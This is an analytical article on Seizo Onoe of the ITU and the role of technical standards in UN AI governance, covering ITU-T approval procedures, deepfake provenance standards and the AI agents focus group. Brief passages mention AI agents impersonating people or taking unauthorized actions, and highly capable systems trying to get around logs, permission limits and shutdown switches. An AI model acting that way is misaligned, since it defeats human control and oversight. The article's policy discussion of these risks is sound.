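# Seizo Onoe on the UN, the ITU and technical standards in global AI governance

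## Onoe's office and the UN's machinery for AI governance

Seizo Onoe is a Japanese telecommunications engineer who directs the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN specialized agency for digital technologies. ITU's members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations. The TSB is the secretariat of ITU-T, the ITU sector that develops technical standards. These are agreed documents on how to build, connect, test or secure a technology, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Since 2024 Onoe has spoken and written about the role of such standards in governing artificial intelligence, while the UN has been setting up its own bodies on the subject. His office gives him a platform in that debate, but less power over the standards than his title might suggest.

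### From NTT DOCOMO to Geneva

Onoe studied electronics at Kyoto University and in 1982 joined NTT, then Japan's public telephone corporation. He moved to its mobile company, NTT DOCOMO, when it was founded in 1992. He became head of radio network development there in 2002, head of research strategy in 2008 and chief technology officer in 2012, according to the CV that ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2025), sent to member states in *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*. In 2017 he became president of a subsidiary, DOCOMO Technology, and in 2021 NTT's chief standardization strategy officer. He worked on the development and deployment of LTE, the radio standard behind 4G phones. His nickname in the industry is "the father of LTE", according to MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Seizo Onoe*.

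Onoe came to ITU from industry, where he spent much of his career on standards work outside the company. According to *ONOE, Seizo CV*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he chaired the standard assembly of ARIB, a Japanese radio standards body, from 2011 to 2022 and joined the board of GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, in 2012.

Member states choose ITU's five top officials by secret ballot, with one vote per country. A winner needs more than half the votes, and nobody may serve more than two four-year terms in the same post, according to ITU's guide to the elections. Onoe was first elected in Bucharest in September 2022. He won in the first round with 93 votes, three more than he needed, against 65 for Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia and 21 for Thomas Zielke of Germany, ITU (2022) reported. He took office on 1 January 2023.

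Onoe ran unopposed for his second term, and member states re-elected him on 13 November 2026 at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, ITU's highest decision-making meeting. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目*, noted that neither ITU nor the Japanese ministry had published his vote count, so it is hard to judge his support from the result. His second and last term as director runs from January 2027 to the end of 2030.

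Fiona Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, counts Onoe among the election winners who leave democratic countries in control of ITU's leadership. She describes years of conflict inside the agency over the UN's part in governing the Internet. The United States and its allies wanted companies, civil society and governments to keep sharing the work, while Russia and China wanted governments in charge. Alexander thinks that conflict is fading. She is hardly a neutral observer, since she was the chief career official on the US side of the Internet's move out of American government oversight. Still, the dispute helps explain why governments pay attention to who runs a technical secretariat.

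### What the director can and cannot do

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), a periodic meeting of ITU-T's members, sets ITU-T's direction. It creates study groups, the expert committees that draft standards, and assigns each a field of work. The assembly's rules of procedure, in ITU's *WTSA-20* (2022), set out the director's duties. ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* still includes that version in its list of resolutions from the assembly's 2024 meeting.

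Most of the director's duties are administrative. He prepares and coordinates the meetings so that they produce "the best results in the shortest possible time". He sets the dates with the chairs' agreement and assigns staff and money within a budget approved by the ITU Council, a governing body of 48 states. He must also keep up cooperation with other standards bodies and encourage members from developing countries to take part. Day to day, the bureau runs the study groups' meetings, organizes the approval process and publishes the results, according to ITU's *General information on TSB*.

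The director has some room for initiative. He may advise the assembly on how to organize the study groups and consult the chairs about candidates to lead them, but the members choose the leaders. He is also responsible, according to ITU's *TSB Contacts*, for regularly updating the sector's work programme in consultation with the chairs, but the assembly approves the programme. Between assemblies, he can take "exceptional measures" to keep the work efficient, within the available funds. He can also let a proposed project skip review by the sector's advisory group if he judges the project urgent and has consulted the chairs concerned. This last power does not apply to projects with policy or regulatory implications, so it would probably be of little use for the more contentious parts of AI.

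These rules give the director no power to write, approve or veto a standard. If a member state believes an approved standard harms it, it may take the case to him, but under the rules he can only pass it to the study group for prompt attention.

His influence comes more from bringing people together. The candidacy papers that Bogdan-Martin circulated mention more than 100 meetings a year, a new Strategic Engagement Department in the bureau and meetings attended by over 30 senior executives. They also list the promotion of AI for Good, ITU's programme and annual Geneva summit on uses of AI, as one of his achievements. This is a candidate's own list of successes, and it is better evidence of the kind of activity the job allows than of the results.

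### How members make an ITU-T standard

ITU-T formally calls its standards Recommendations. Work on a Recommendation begins with a Question, ITU's term for a project with a defined area of study. A new Question needs some members, normally at least four, to commit to supporting it, for example by supplying an editor or hosting meetings.

Members then send in contributions, which are written proposals for the study group to discuss. ITU describes Questions as "driven by contributions", and a study group may drop a Question if nobody has contributed to it at three meetings in a row. So if governments and companies don't bring proposals on some aspect of AI, the secretariat can't fill the gap by drafting a standard itself.

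Experts in the study group turn the proposals into a draft. The group aims for consensus and avoids votes, in which only member states could take part. Once the draft is mature, it goes through one of two approval routes.

Purely technical standards normally take the alternative approval process. The steps, as set out in ITU's *About AAP*, are these:

1. The study group "consents" to the draft, meaning that it considers the text ready.
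2. A last call opens, normally for four weeks, in which member states and member companies can comment.
3. If nobody raises a problem of substance, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise the experts try to resolve the comments.
4. The revised text may go through an additional review of about three weeks, or back to a study group meeting for a decision.

The vast majority of standards are approved through this process. ITU says it takes two months on average and five weeks at the shortest, compared with around four years to approve and publish a standard until the mid-1990s. The two-month average covers approval but not drafting.

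Standards with policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt, go by default through the traditional approval process, in which governments decide. At least three months before the study group meets, the director announces the planned decision and asks member states, but not companies, whether the group may consider approval. The process goes ahead if at least 70 percent of the replies are favourable or if no state replies. Member states' delegations must then approve the text unopposed at the meeting. A hesitant delegation can abstain, put a reservation on record or ask for up to four more weeks to consider its position.

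In training slides for study group leaders, ITU (2023) explained that one opposing member state stops the traditional process, and two stop the alternative one. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because the closer a draft comes to public policy, the more likely it is to go through the traditional process, where a single government can block it. Members can move a draft from one process to the other, but they need good grounds, and they may struggle to agree on whether a text has "policy implications". When a study group fails to agree, the last resort is the assembly.

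ITU says that its Recommendations, of which more than 6,000 are in force, are non-mandatory until a country adopts them in its law. Even a standard that every government has accepted is therefore not binding at first. Members of ITU-T agree on a text without promising to apply it. Most apply it anyway, and ITU gives two reasons: the standards are of high quality, and they make it possible for networks to connect across the world. The second reason seems stronger, because an operator that ignores the common specifications risks being unable to exchange traffic with everyone else. Some AI standards would create the same pressure, such as a shared format that different companies' systems must be able to read. A standard for testing a model's safety would not, because the model runs just as well without it, so the pressure would have to come from a regulator, a customer or an insurer.

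### The UN's bodies on AI governance

The UN's main effort on AI governance grew up outside ITU-T. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts who could recommend but not decide. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 with seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance
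- an AI standards exchange
- a capacity development network
- a global fund for AI
- a global AI data framework
- an AI office within the UN Secretariat

That same month UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, together with the broader Pact for the Future. One of the Compact's five objectives is better international governance of AI. Under that objective, governments adopted two of the Advisory Body's recommendations, the scientific panel and the dialogue (IISD, 2025). They also called on standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards. The Compact is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so it does not legally bind governments, and standards bodies are free to decline.

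Governments took most of another year, in consultation with others, to negotiate how the two new bodies would work. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up both in a single resolution, A/RES/79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and governments and others discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and an independent review. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The General Assembly wanted the Panel's work to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Panel members can tell governments what the research shows about a risk, but they can't require a safeguard, license a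 model or set a standard.

The Panel published its preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue. Its members outlined trends in AI and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Guterres took three points from the report: how fast AI is developing, how concentrated power over it is, and how persuasive AI-enabled falsehoods have become. Bengio put the second point more sharply, saying in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. The warning about safeguards applies directly to standards, because a standard that takes years to draft may describe systems that developers have already replaced.

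The Global Dialogue formally launched on 25 September 2025 and held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. During six months of consultations before the session, organizations and individuals made more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue beyond July.

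Over the two days participants discussed the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister and co-chair of the safety discussion, said that effective governance doesn't require uniform rules and that shared standards and evidence can connect different approaches. On the divides, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, said that a lack of oversight capacity is one of the least discussed gaps. A country without people who can check compliance gains little from any standard. Linda Bonyo, who heads the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained that even well-meaning discussions of AI governance take place disproportionately in Geneva.

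The Dialogue gives every government an equal seat, which is new for a forum on AI with a General Assembly mandate. It is meant for governments to share practices and national experience and build common approaches. That can help prepare for an agreement, but the participants cannot impose rules on a country or a company.

ITU's role in the Dialogue resembles the TSB's role in standards. For the first session, ITU and the UN's education and culture agency, UNESCO, coordinated a joint secretariat that also included the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's executive office. ITU helped prepare the meeting but gained no authority over its subject. Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel has authority over ITU-T, whose study groups answer to their own assembly. If a minister in Geneva calls for a common standard on AI testing, ITU-T takes it up as a project only when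 enough members agree to support the work and someone submits a draft.

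## Onoe's argument that standards put AI governance into practice

Onoe argues that standards settle practical details that laws and declarations leave open. A law can require an AI system to be secure or a fake video to carry a label, but engineers still have to decide what counts as secure and how the label works. He has made this argument in pieces, mostly in short speeches and articles, so the claims below are his but their order is a reconstruction.

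1. Governments set rules, and standards give people the means to keep them. In 2024 he said that "technical standards can provide practical tools to uphold these rules", according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. His example was security controls, which help to ensure safety and privacy.
2. Companies agree on standards because they gain from them. In July 2025 he described standards as "global business deals", in the wording of the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping an AI-driven future* (2025). The deals give companies the confidence to keep innovating and investing.
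3. Standards also carry shared principles, which "must be embedded in the standards we develop", as he wrote in his foreword to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. In December 2025 he described standards as "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by", according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*.
4. Open standards let a country use AI on its own terms without cutting itself off from others. Very few countries can build all the chips, models and applications they need, argued Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, but with open standards they can still choose whom to buy from and whom to work with.

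Onoe's argument involves both technical interoperability, which lets systems from different makers work together, and regulatory interoperability, which lets a company satisfy several countries' rules by the same means. His remarks on business deals and choosing suppliers concern the first, and his remarks on rules and principles concern the second. He moves from one to the other without much argument. A common file format lets one company's phone play another company's video, but two governments may still disagree about what proves that the video is genuine.

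Others have made the link more explicitly. On a panel in July 2025, Sung Hwan Cho, the president of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), said that standards could bridge different regulatory frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Onoe, who was on the same panel, talked about cooperation among standards bodies instead.

Onoe came closest to making the missing argument in 2024, when he gave an example from telecoms. He said that regulators who want good service quality work with companies that specialize in measuring it, and together they write standards that capture "the common understanding between companies and regulators". The argument could be that a standard sets how to measure dropped calls, for example, so that companies can run the same test everywhere while each regulator decides how many dropped calls are too many. This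 works only if governments want to measure the same thing.

### The mobile phone precedent

Onoe's main evidence comes from the mobile industry, where he made his career. In a lecture in Tokyo on 24 December 2025, published as Onoe (2026), in *国際標準化の動向* ("Trends in international standardization"), he called mobile networks the clearest success of standardization. In 1G, the first generation, countries used incompatible systems. These converged over the following generations until 4G had a single standard, LTE, whose specifications came from the industry partnership 3GPP rather than from ITU. Onoe credits this convergence with making smartphones affordable and letting people use them in much the same way almost anywhere in the world.

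His explanation is a cycle in which the market grows and the cost of each device falls when many companies adopt a standard. Companies that build to the same standard also compete for the same customers, which lowers prices further. Lower prices bring in more users, and Telecom Review quotes him as saying that this encourages "further adoption of technical standards". On a November 2023 slide published by ITU (2023), the chain ends in "universal affordable services".

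He told the Tokyo audience that deciding on a standard therefore has no value in itself, and that a standard starts to matter when companies implement, deploy and spread it. This is a demanding test for the head of a standards secretariat to set, and a better one than counting publications. In the same lecture he said that there were already more than 400 AI-related standards. By his own test, that number means little until someone finds out how many are in use.

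The mobile story is good evidence that common standards can lower prices, but judging by Onoe's own account, a single standard seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a great success. Customers also have to want what it makes possible. Onoe is known for a "second law", announced in 2017, that only even-numbered generations of mobile technology become great successes. By that law 2G was a great success, although the industry had not yet converged on one standard. 5G does have a unified standard, but he told the Tokyo audience that it was not yet a great success, with operators still debating how to make money from it.

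Agreement was hard to reach, too. Onoe recalled in a 2022 interview with ITU News Magazine that the major players had a "fierce debate" over 3G, which was meant to have a unified global standard. The path from 1G to 4G took about three decades. The rival camps at least all wanted phones that worked and sold, while governments that regulate AI don't always share an aim.

### Deepfakes as the working example

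In the Tokyo lecture, Onoe also gave his clearest account of which AI harms concern him. He said the problem is that AI is already doing real harm in some areas, not a story about it conquering the world. He named deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation, which AI helps to spread faster. He thought standards could help, and cited the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration as a good example of how standardization can help put AI governance into practice. ITU convenes the collaboration with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

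The example is a good one for seeing what his argument requires, because it has a rule, a standard and a test.

China has required platforms to label AI-generated content since 2023, according to the collaboration's first policy paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025). If a similar rule applied to a company that sells an AI video generator, the company would need a label that other companies' software can read and that a forger can't easily alter.

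One standard that meets this need is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

1. When the generator exports a video, it attaches a record of the video's provenance, meaning where the video came from and what has happened to it.
2. The generator signs the record cryptographically. If someone later tampers with the record or the video, the signature no longer matches, and a viewer's software can detect the change.
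3. Editing programs add their own steps in a fixed vocabulary, with terms such as "created", "opened" and "edited". Each step can carry a marker for the use of AI, so a viewer can tell a photograph that someone retouched with AI from one that AI generated, as C2PA explains.
4. A company can also put an invisible watermark in the video and keep a digital fingerprint of it. These help people find the record again if it gets separated from the file.

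For the next step, testing, C2PA runs a conformance programme to ensure that different companies' products create, read and validate the credentials consistently, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026). A regulator could accept a pass as evidence that the video company has met the labelling rule. If the company fails the test or doesn't take it, any penalty has to come from the law.

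A pass shows that a product handles provenance records correctly, but not that the events in a video really happened. A missing record doesn't prove that a video is fake either, because many ordinary cameras and programs don't write one. The bigger weakness is that someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no credentials. Software that looks for signs of manipulation could catch some of these cases, but Buttle and Parokkil describe detection as a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade it.

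Adoption, Onoe's own measure, is encouraging but hard to interpret. More than 6,000 of the coalition's members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials by February 2026, according to C2PA (2026). This figure counts organizations and doesn't measure what share of the videos people see carry a credential, or how many viewers check.

The collaboration itself has so far published guides to the field. ITU and its partners announced it at the AI for Good summit in 2024, and it published its first two papers in July 2025. The technical paper covers more than 35 standards in five groups: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. It is also meant to show where standards are missing. The policy paper has checklists for regulators and technology companies and a table of options for what to regulate and how strictly. The collaboration's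 members include Adobe, Microsoft, a Chinese government-linked think tank and the human rights organization Witness, according to Sala (2025), in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*. In July 2026, the collaboration published an update of the technical paper and a paper on how laws on generative AI are developing in different regions.

None of these papers is a standard. The 2025 policy paper has a disclaimer that it did not go through the three organizations' formal approval processes. It also leaves open whether generative AI and content authentication should have a compliance scheme like the one the European Union designed for high-risk AI systems. Formal standards work is going on elsewhere. ISO has been turning Content Credentials into an international standard, ISO 22144, and the policy paper lists ITU projects on authenticating multimedia content and on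 digital watermarking.

The deepfake case supports Onoe's claim that a rule needs technical tools. It gives weaker support to the idea that formal international bodies will supply them first, since an industry coalition produced the most developed tool.

### Identity and trust for AI agents

Onoe most recently applied this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as making a payment. He wrote in July 2026 that standards "need to keep pace" with them, and noted that automated traffic had passed half of all Internet traffic much sooner than anyone expected.

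That month ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. Focus groups are temporary, open to non-members, and do preparatory work for standards. This one reports to Study Group 17, ITU-T's expert group on security. It will address risks including agents that impersonate people or organizations and agents that take unauthorized actions, according to ITU (2026). Onoe described the group as "an open platform designed to help everyone move forward with confidence and certainty".

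If someone asked an agent to book a flight, the airline's system would need to check whose agent it is, whether the person allowed it to spend this much, and whether that permission still holds. Existing identity systems mostly serve people and fixed machines, and they handle such delegation badly. The focus group's terms of reference therefore include studying how to record a person's permission and how to revoke trust in an agent whose behaviour changes. The group is also to study when a human should step in and what records an auditor would need.

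The easier part of this problem, showing who is acting, resembles the deepfake case. The airline and the customer both want to know, so they have a reason to adopt a common method, and Onoe's adoption cycle could plausibly start. Judging whether an agent will behave well is much harder. The group is supposed to identify criteria and benchmarks for trustworthiness, safety and human oversight, so it doesn't have them yet.

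The group's remit is also narrower than the launch publicity might suggest. It does preparatory work and cannot issue a standard. Its terms of reference exclude "AI governance", the protocols that agents use to communicate, and the content of national digital IDs, which they leave to each country. ITU planned the first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and the second for Geneva in January 2027.

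### Can standards keep up?

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said at the July 2025 panel that the typical cycle for developing standards is too slow and "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". He wanted standards bodies to work together more closely and bring in other disciplines, but warned against centralizing the work while the field is still taking shape.

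A few minutes later, Onoe said that AI was evolving very fast and that "we want to ensure that our standards keep pace with this evolution", according to ITU's printed account. He pointed to new forms of cooperation among standards bodies, such as the authenticity collaboration. In Tokyo he added that ITU-T's study groups were considering holding fewer meetings and shortening sessions that last around two weeks. These steps are sensible but modest next to Gill's complaint.

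The timetables give Onoe's argument little support. The authenticity collaboration took over a year to produce its first papers. The focus group on agents is due to have met twice by six months after its launch, and Study Group 17 would still have to draft and approve any standard that resulted. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the study group, said that it was deliberately taking time to get the foundations right. That may be wise, but companies are deploying agents now, and many organizations don't know how many they are running, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*.

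Gill's objection applies more to some standards than to others. A format for recording that AI made a video can stay useful through many generations of video models because it doesn't depend on how the models work, whereas a benchmark for whether an agent is trustworthy could go out of date with the next model. Onoe's reply to Gill would be stronger if he drew this distinction.

### Voluntary tools and political choices

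Onoe said in May 2024 that standards represent a "voluntary commitment to new ways of working together", according to Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future* (2024). He responds to the worry that companies will ignore them by pointing to the adoption cycle, in which a standard spreads because it benefits those who adopt it. That is convincing for a news agency that wants readers to trust its pictures, but it doesn't address a fraudster, who profits from the absence of a label. For such cases the argument has to return to its starting point, rules that governments set and enforce.

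Some disagreements about AI are also not technical. The policy paper's survey of national laws has several examples. Singapore's government can order corrections to false content or block access to it, and critics worry about free speech. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on misinformation because its constitution protects speech. Both countries could use the same format for provenance records, but that wouldn't settle whether a government may order a post's author to correct it. Governments might also disagree about whether a photographer who documents abuses should be able to leave their name out of the record.

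Onoe's nearest reply is that standards must come from an inclusive and transparent process. In the 2025 foreword, he wrote that at ITU "all participants' voices are heard, and every step forward is determined by consensus decision". A fair process can keep one country or company from imposing its preferences, but it can't produce agreement between governments that want different things. In the Seoul Statement of December 2025, ITU, ISO and IEC promised to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights interact, acknowledging that technical work involves these questions. Onoe has said little about how to settle them.

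He has said even less about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. In Tokyo he set aside AI conquest to focus on present harms, but he gave no argument that the risk is small. Deepfakes suit his argument partly because the rule is easy to turn into a test of whether a file carries a valid record. A rule that an AI system must stay under human control is much harder to turn into a test. A standard could require a log of the system's actions, limits on its permissions and a way to switch it off, and a tester could check that all of these exist. But until researchers develop a test for whether a very capable system would try to get around these safeguards, standards bodies can't agree on one.

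The focus group on agents comes closer to addressing this problem than Onoe's lecture did. ITU wants the group to preserve "meaningful human control" over tasks such as running critical infrastructure, and ITU's security experts count unintended AI behaviour among the growing dangers. But most of the group's planned work is about establishing an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do, and a properly identified and authorised agent can still do something its owner didn't want.

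## What Onoe says about the UN initiatives and ITU's part in them

Onoe has referred to several of the UN's AI initiatives since 2024, usually to show that the world wants more AI standards. He has said much less about what the initiatives should achieve or how standards bodies should work with them.

### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

Onoe (2024) wrote *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world* on 14 October 2024, about three weeks after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. He said that standards and capacity building must help to make AI governance responsible, and that the G20, the High-level Advisory Body, the Compact and ITU's own AI for Good summit had placed "great emphasis" on this during the year. He wrote that ITU, together with ISO and IEC, was "well positioned to meet this expectation", and called for "global investment in our work on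 AI".

He held this view of ITU before the Advisory Body and the Compact gave it new support. In May 2024 he told the AI for Good summit that the three organizations were "uniquely positioned to guide coordinated action" on standards, according to Digital Watch.

By July 2025 Onoe was listing more supporters. He said that "every global platform" had recognized the need for trusted standards over the past year, and named the Compact, the World Economic Forum, the G20, AI summits in Paris and Kigali, and ITU-T's own assembly in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he promised, "We will meet the world's high expectations".

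Other ITU leaders have drawn on the Compact. Bogdan-Martin said in October 2024 that the need was to "turn broad principles into clear and implementable standards", according to IT Edge News' *ITU advances work on latest UN calls for global AI standards*. In March 2025 ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, Tomas Lamanauskas, wrote in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* that the standards community had "responded to this call immediately".

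Onoe is right that the UN asked for AI standards and saw a role for ITU. The Advisory Body suggested that ITU, ISO, IEC and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also develops standards, could jointly lead a summit on AI standards. Onoe doesn't mention that the body's members also had serious complaints about the standards these organizations had already produced.

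### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

Onoe's clearest remark about the Global Dialogue is that it would "not coincidentally" first meet in Geneva in July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. He wrote this in October 2025, in *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world*, and seems to have meant that the summit made Geneva the natural place for the Dialogue. The Advisory Body had suggested starting a policy dialogue alongside existing meetings in New York and Geneva, and had named AI for Good as one of the gatherings to draw on.

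In the same article he wrote that governments provide "essential leadership" while the technical community "helps clarify their vision and strategic priorities". This could describe what standards experts might do at the Dialogue, although he didn't make the connection himself. After the Dialogue met, Onoe published his takeaways from that week's AI for Good summit and mentioned neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel.

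Onoe appears to have made no public statement about the Scientific Panel. His October 2025 article mentions the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue, but discusses only the Dialogue.

The most likely explanation is the division of work inside ITU. In his Tokyo lecture of December 2025, Onoe said that ITU Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin was herself active on AI governance as the debate grew. She also welcomed delegates to the Dialogue, which she described as "informed by an independent scientific panel" in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026). ITU helps run the secretariats of both the Panel and the Dialogue, and took an "active role" in selecting the Panel's members, according to her report to the ITU Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (ITU, 2026).

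On the July 2025 panel that launched a database of AI standards, Gill said that standards work should connect with both the Scientific Panel and the UN's policy dialogue. According to Digital Watch, he called these connections "important directions for the future" and hoped that the standards summit in Seoul that December would start some of them. Onoe, who spoke a few minutes later, talked about the database and did not address these connections.

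If the Scientific Panel found that a common safeguard fails in a predictable way, and a member brought the finding to a study group, the group could in principle write a test for that failure. Onoe hasn't said whether his bureau would encourage members to bring such findings, or whether the Panel's reports should influence the work programme in some other way.

### The standards exchange that the Advisory Body proposed

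The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) sets out the Advisory Body's complaints about AI standards. Its members counted 117 of them across ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE by June 2024. They found that the standards had no common language, and that terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions. There was little to connect standards that served narrow technical purposes with those meant to incorporate ethical principles. Few agreed standards covered AI's energy use, and standards bodies didn't properly integrate human rights into their work. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, worried that inconsistent standards would raise their costs.

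The Advisory Body therefore recommended an AI standards exchange with three tasks:

- keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems
- debate and evaluate the standards and the ways in which standards bodies make them
- identify gaps where new standards are needed

The exchange would bring together people from national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and the Scientific Panel. It would have strong ties to the Panel on technical questions and to the policy dialogue on ethical, legal and political ones. The Advisory Body wanted the UN system to be a "clearing house" where people could compare existing standards, debate them and perhaps settle on common terms, rather than to add more standards.

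In the Compact, governments made a looser request, calling on standards bodies to cooperate and mentioning safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. They did not set up the exchange or say who should belong to one, so the standards bodies were largely free to decide how to cooperate.

### Resolution 101

ITU-T's members adopted a new resolution on AI at their assembly in New Delhi in October 2024, a month after the Compact. Onoe later called the resolution "a powerful statement".

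The text of ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) is more modest than that. Members told the study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies (ICTs), for example in network management, energy use and security, and to review existing AI standards periodically. Members asked Onoe to share information about this work, particularly with developing countries. He and ITU's other top officials are to support AI for Good, look for chances to cooperate with other organizations and advise countries on using the standards.

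All the standards work in the resolution concerns AI in relation to telecommunications and ICTs. Members noted that many other organizations were developing AI standards within their own mandates. They recalled two General Assembly resolutions on AI from earlier in 2024, but not the Compact or the Advisory Body's report.

The resolution is good evidence that members want ITU-T to work on AI in its own field, but weak evidence that they see it as the body to answer the UN's wider call. Onoe was more measured in Tokyo, where he said that the assembly's new resolutions had clarified the sector's involvement in fields such as AI and set priorities. He said the job now was to carry out the resolutions, which included finding the money. In March 2026, ITU's secretariat told the Council that it had asked for additional funding for its AI activities.

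### The New Delhi and Seoul summits

ITU and its partners have followed the Advisory Body's suggestion of an annual AI standards summit more closely than any other part of its proposal. ITU organized the first International AI Standards Summit with ISO and IEC in New Delhi on 14–18 October 2024, while members were there for the assembly. Lamanauskas cited the summit as evidence of an immediate response to the Compact. But it opened only about three weeks after governments adopted the Compact, so the organizers had probably planned much of it beforehand.

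The second summit can more plausibly be called a response to the UN. The three organizations called it a "direct response" to the UN's call to improve AI governance through standards when they announced it in New Delhi, according to The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024). The summit took place in Seoul on 2–3 December 2025, hosted by a Korean government agency. IEEE, which the Advisory Body had wanted as a joint leader, was not an organizer.

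ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports that about 270 people from 49 countries took part in the summit. They came from governments, regulators, companies, universities and civil society as well as standards bodies. This mix of participants resembles that of the proposed exchange, though the summit lasted only two days.

Its main result was the Seoul Statement, in which ITU, ISO and IEC made four commitments:

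- to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, which means considering how AI affects people and society as well as how it works
- to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights interact
- to strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards
- to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI capacity building

The first two commitments respond to the Advisory Body's criticisms. Lamanauskas had already said that the three organizations were working with the UN human rights office to bring human rights into technical standards. But the Statement has no deadlines, targets or budget, so it would be hard to show in a few years that they had failed to keep it. The organizations also did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, although Gill had hoped the summit would start connections with both.

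In ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), Onoe welcomed the Statement and said that its vision called for diverse expertise, collaboration and consensus, and that this was "exactly what drives our standards work". So he presented the commitments as a continuation of what ITU already does. The Advisory Body's members had looked at the results of that work and concluded that standards bodies needed to change how they did it.

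### The database as a standards exchange

The most concrete result is the AI Standards Exchange Database. In October 2024, as work on it began, Onoe described it as "a key priority" for Gill, then the UN's technology envoy. It went live at AI for Good on 11 July 2025, a day ITU titled the "International AI Standards Exchange". Bilel Jamoussi, Onoe's deputy and his former rival in the 2022 election, presented it as a response to both the Compact and Resolution 101.

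The database opened with over 700 standards and technical reports from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's core protocols. Users can search by keyword and filter the results by industry, application and the human activity the AI system automates. They can also see which standards are in force and which are drafts, according to ITU. In the demonstration, a search for AI in health returned three IEEE standards with links to each. Jamoussi said a steering committee of the participating standards bodies would oversee the database and that training materials would follow in 2026.

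By March 2026 it had more than 800 entries. By July it also covered standards from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and TTA, its South Korean counterpart.

A health ministry that wants to check whether an AI diagnostic tool treats different groups of patients fairly, for example, can find the relevant standards in one place instead of searching seven websites. This covers a large part of the first task in the Advisory Body's proposal, the register.

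The official may then find that two standards define "fairness" differently. The database doesn't resolve this, because it lists standards, not agreed definitions. Separately, a joint ISO and IEC committee on AI develops common terminology. Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary-general, said in 2024 that agreeing on what terms mean would be "already a huge contribution", according to Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024).

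The official also won't be able to learn from the database which of the two standards is better. Judging standards was the exchange's second task, and it is the hardest for standards bodies to take on because they would have to judge each other's work in public. The steering committee consists of the organizations whose standards are in the catalogue, but the Advisory Body wanted companies, civil society and the Scientific Panel to take part in the judging.

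Finding gaps, the third task, falls somewhere in between. If a search on a risk returns nothing, a new standard may be needed. But it could also be that nobody needs one, or that an organization outside the database has already written one, so someone has to investigate. The authenticity collaboration has done this for deepfakes, and ITU, ISO and IEC have a group that coordinates their technical work programmes. Individual study groups can also fill gaps. For example, ITU-T's group on the environment has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, which is related to the Advisory Body's complaint about energy use.

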